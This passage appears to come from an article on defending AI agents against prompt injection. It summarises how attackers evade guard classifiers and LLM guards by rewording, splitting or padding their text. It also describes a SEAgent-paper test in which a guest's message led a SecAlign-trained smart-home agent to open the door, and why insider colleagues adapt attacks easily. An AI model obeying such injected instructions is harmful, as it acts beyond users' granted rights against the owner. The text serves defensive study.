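Attackers who know about a guard can look for text that it misses but the agent still follows. The SEAgent paper cites work in which attackers used automated search to defeat classifiers used as guards. If the guard is itself a large language model, an attacker can also try to inject instructions into it. GitHub Next describes content filtering as a cat-and-mouse game, in which attackers reword their text, divide it between fields or surround it with harmless material.

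Training the agent's model to resist injection has a similar weakness. The SEAgent paper tested SecAlign, a defence of this type, in a simulated smart home where guests could leave messages but couldn't open the front door. It combined the owner's request to read the messages with a guest's instruction to open the door, and found that the attack remained practical. The guest was a legitimate user with limited rights, like Tomas in the ticket tracker.

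Colleagues can also adapt their attacks more easily than strangers can, because they can study how people in the company write genuine instructions and often see how other people's agents respond to their comments.
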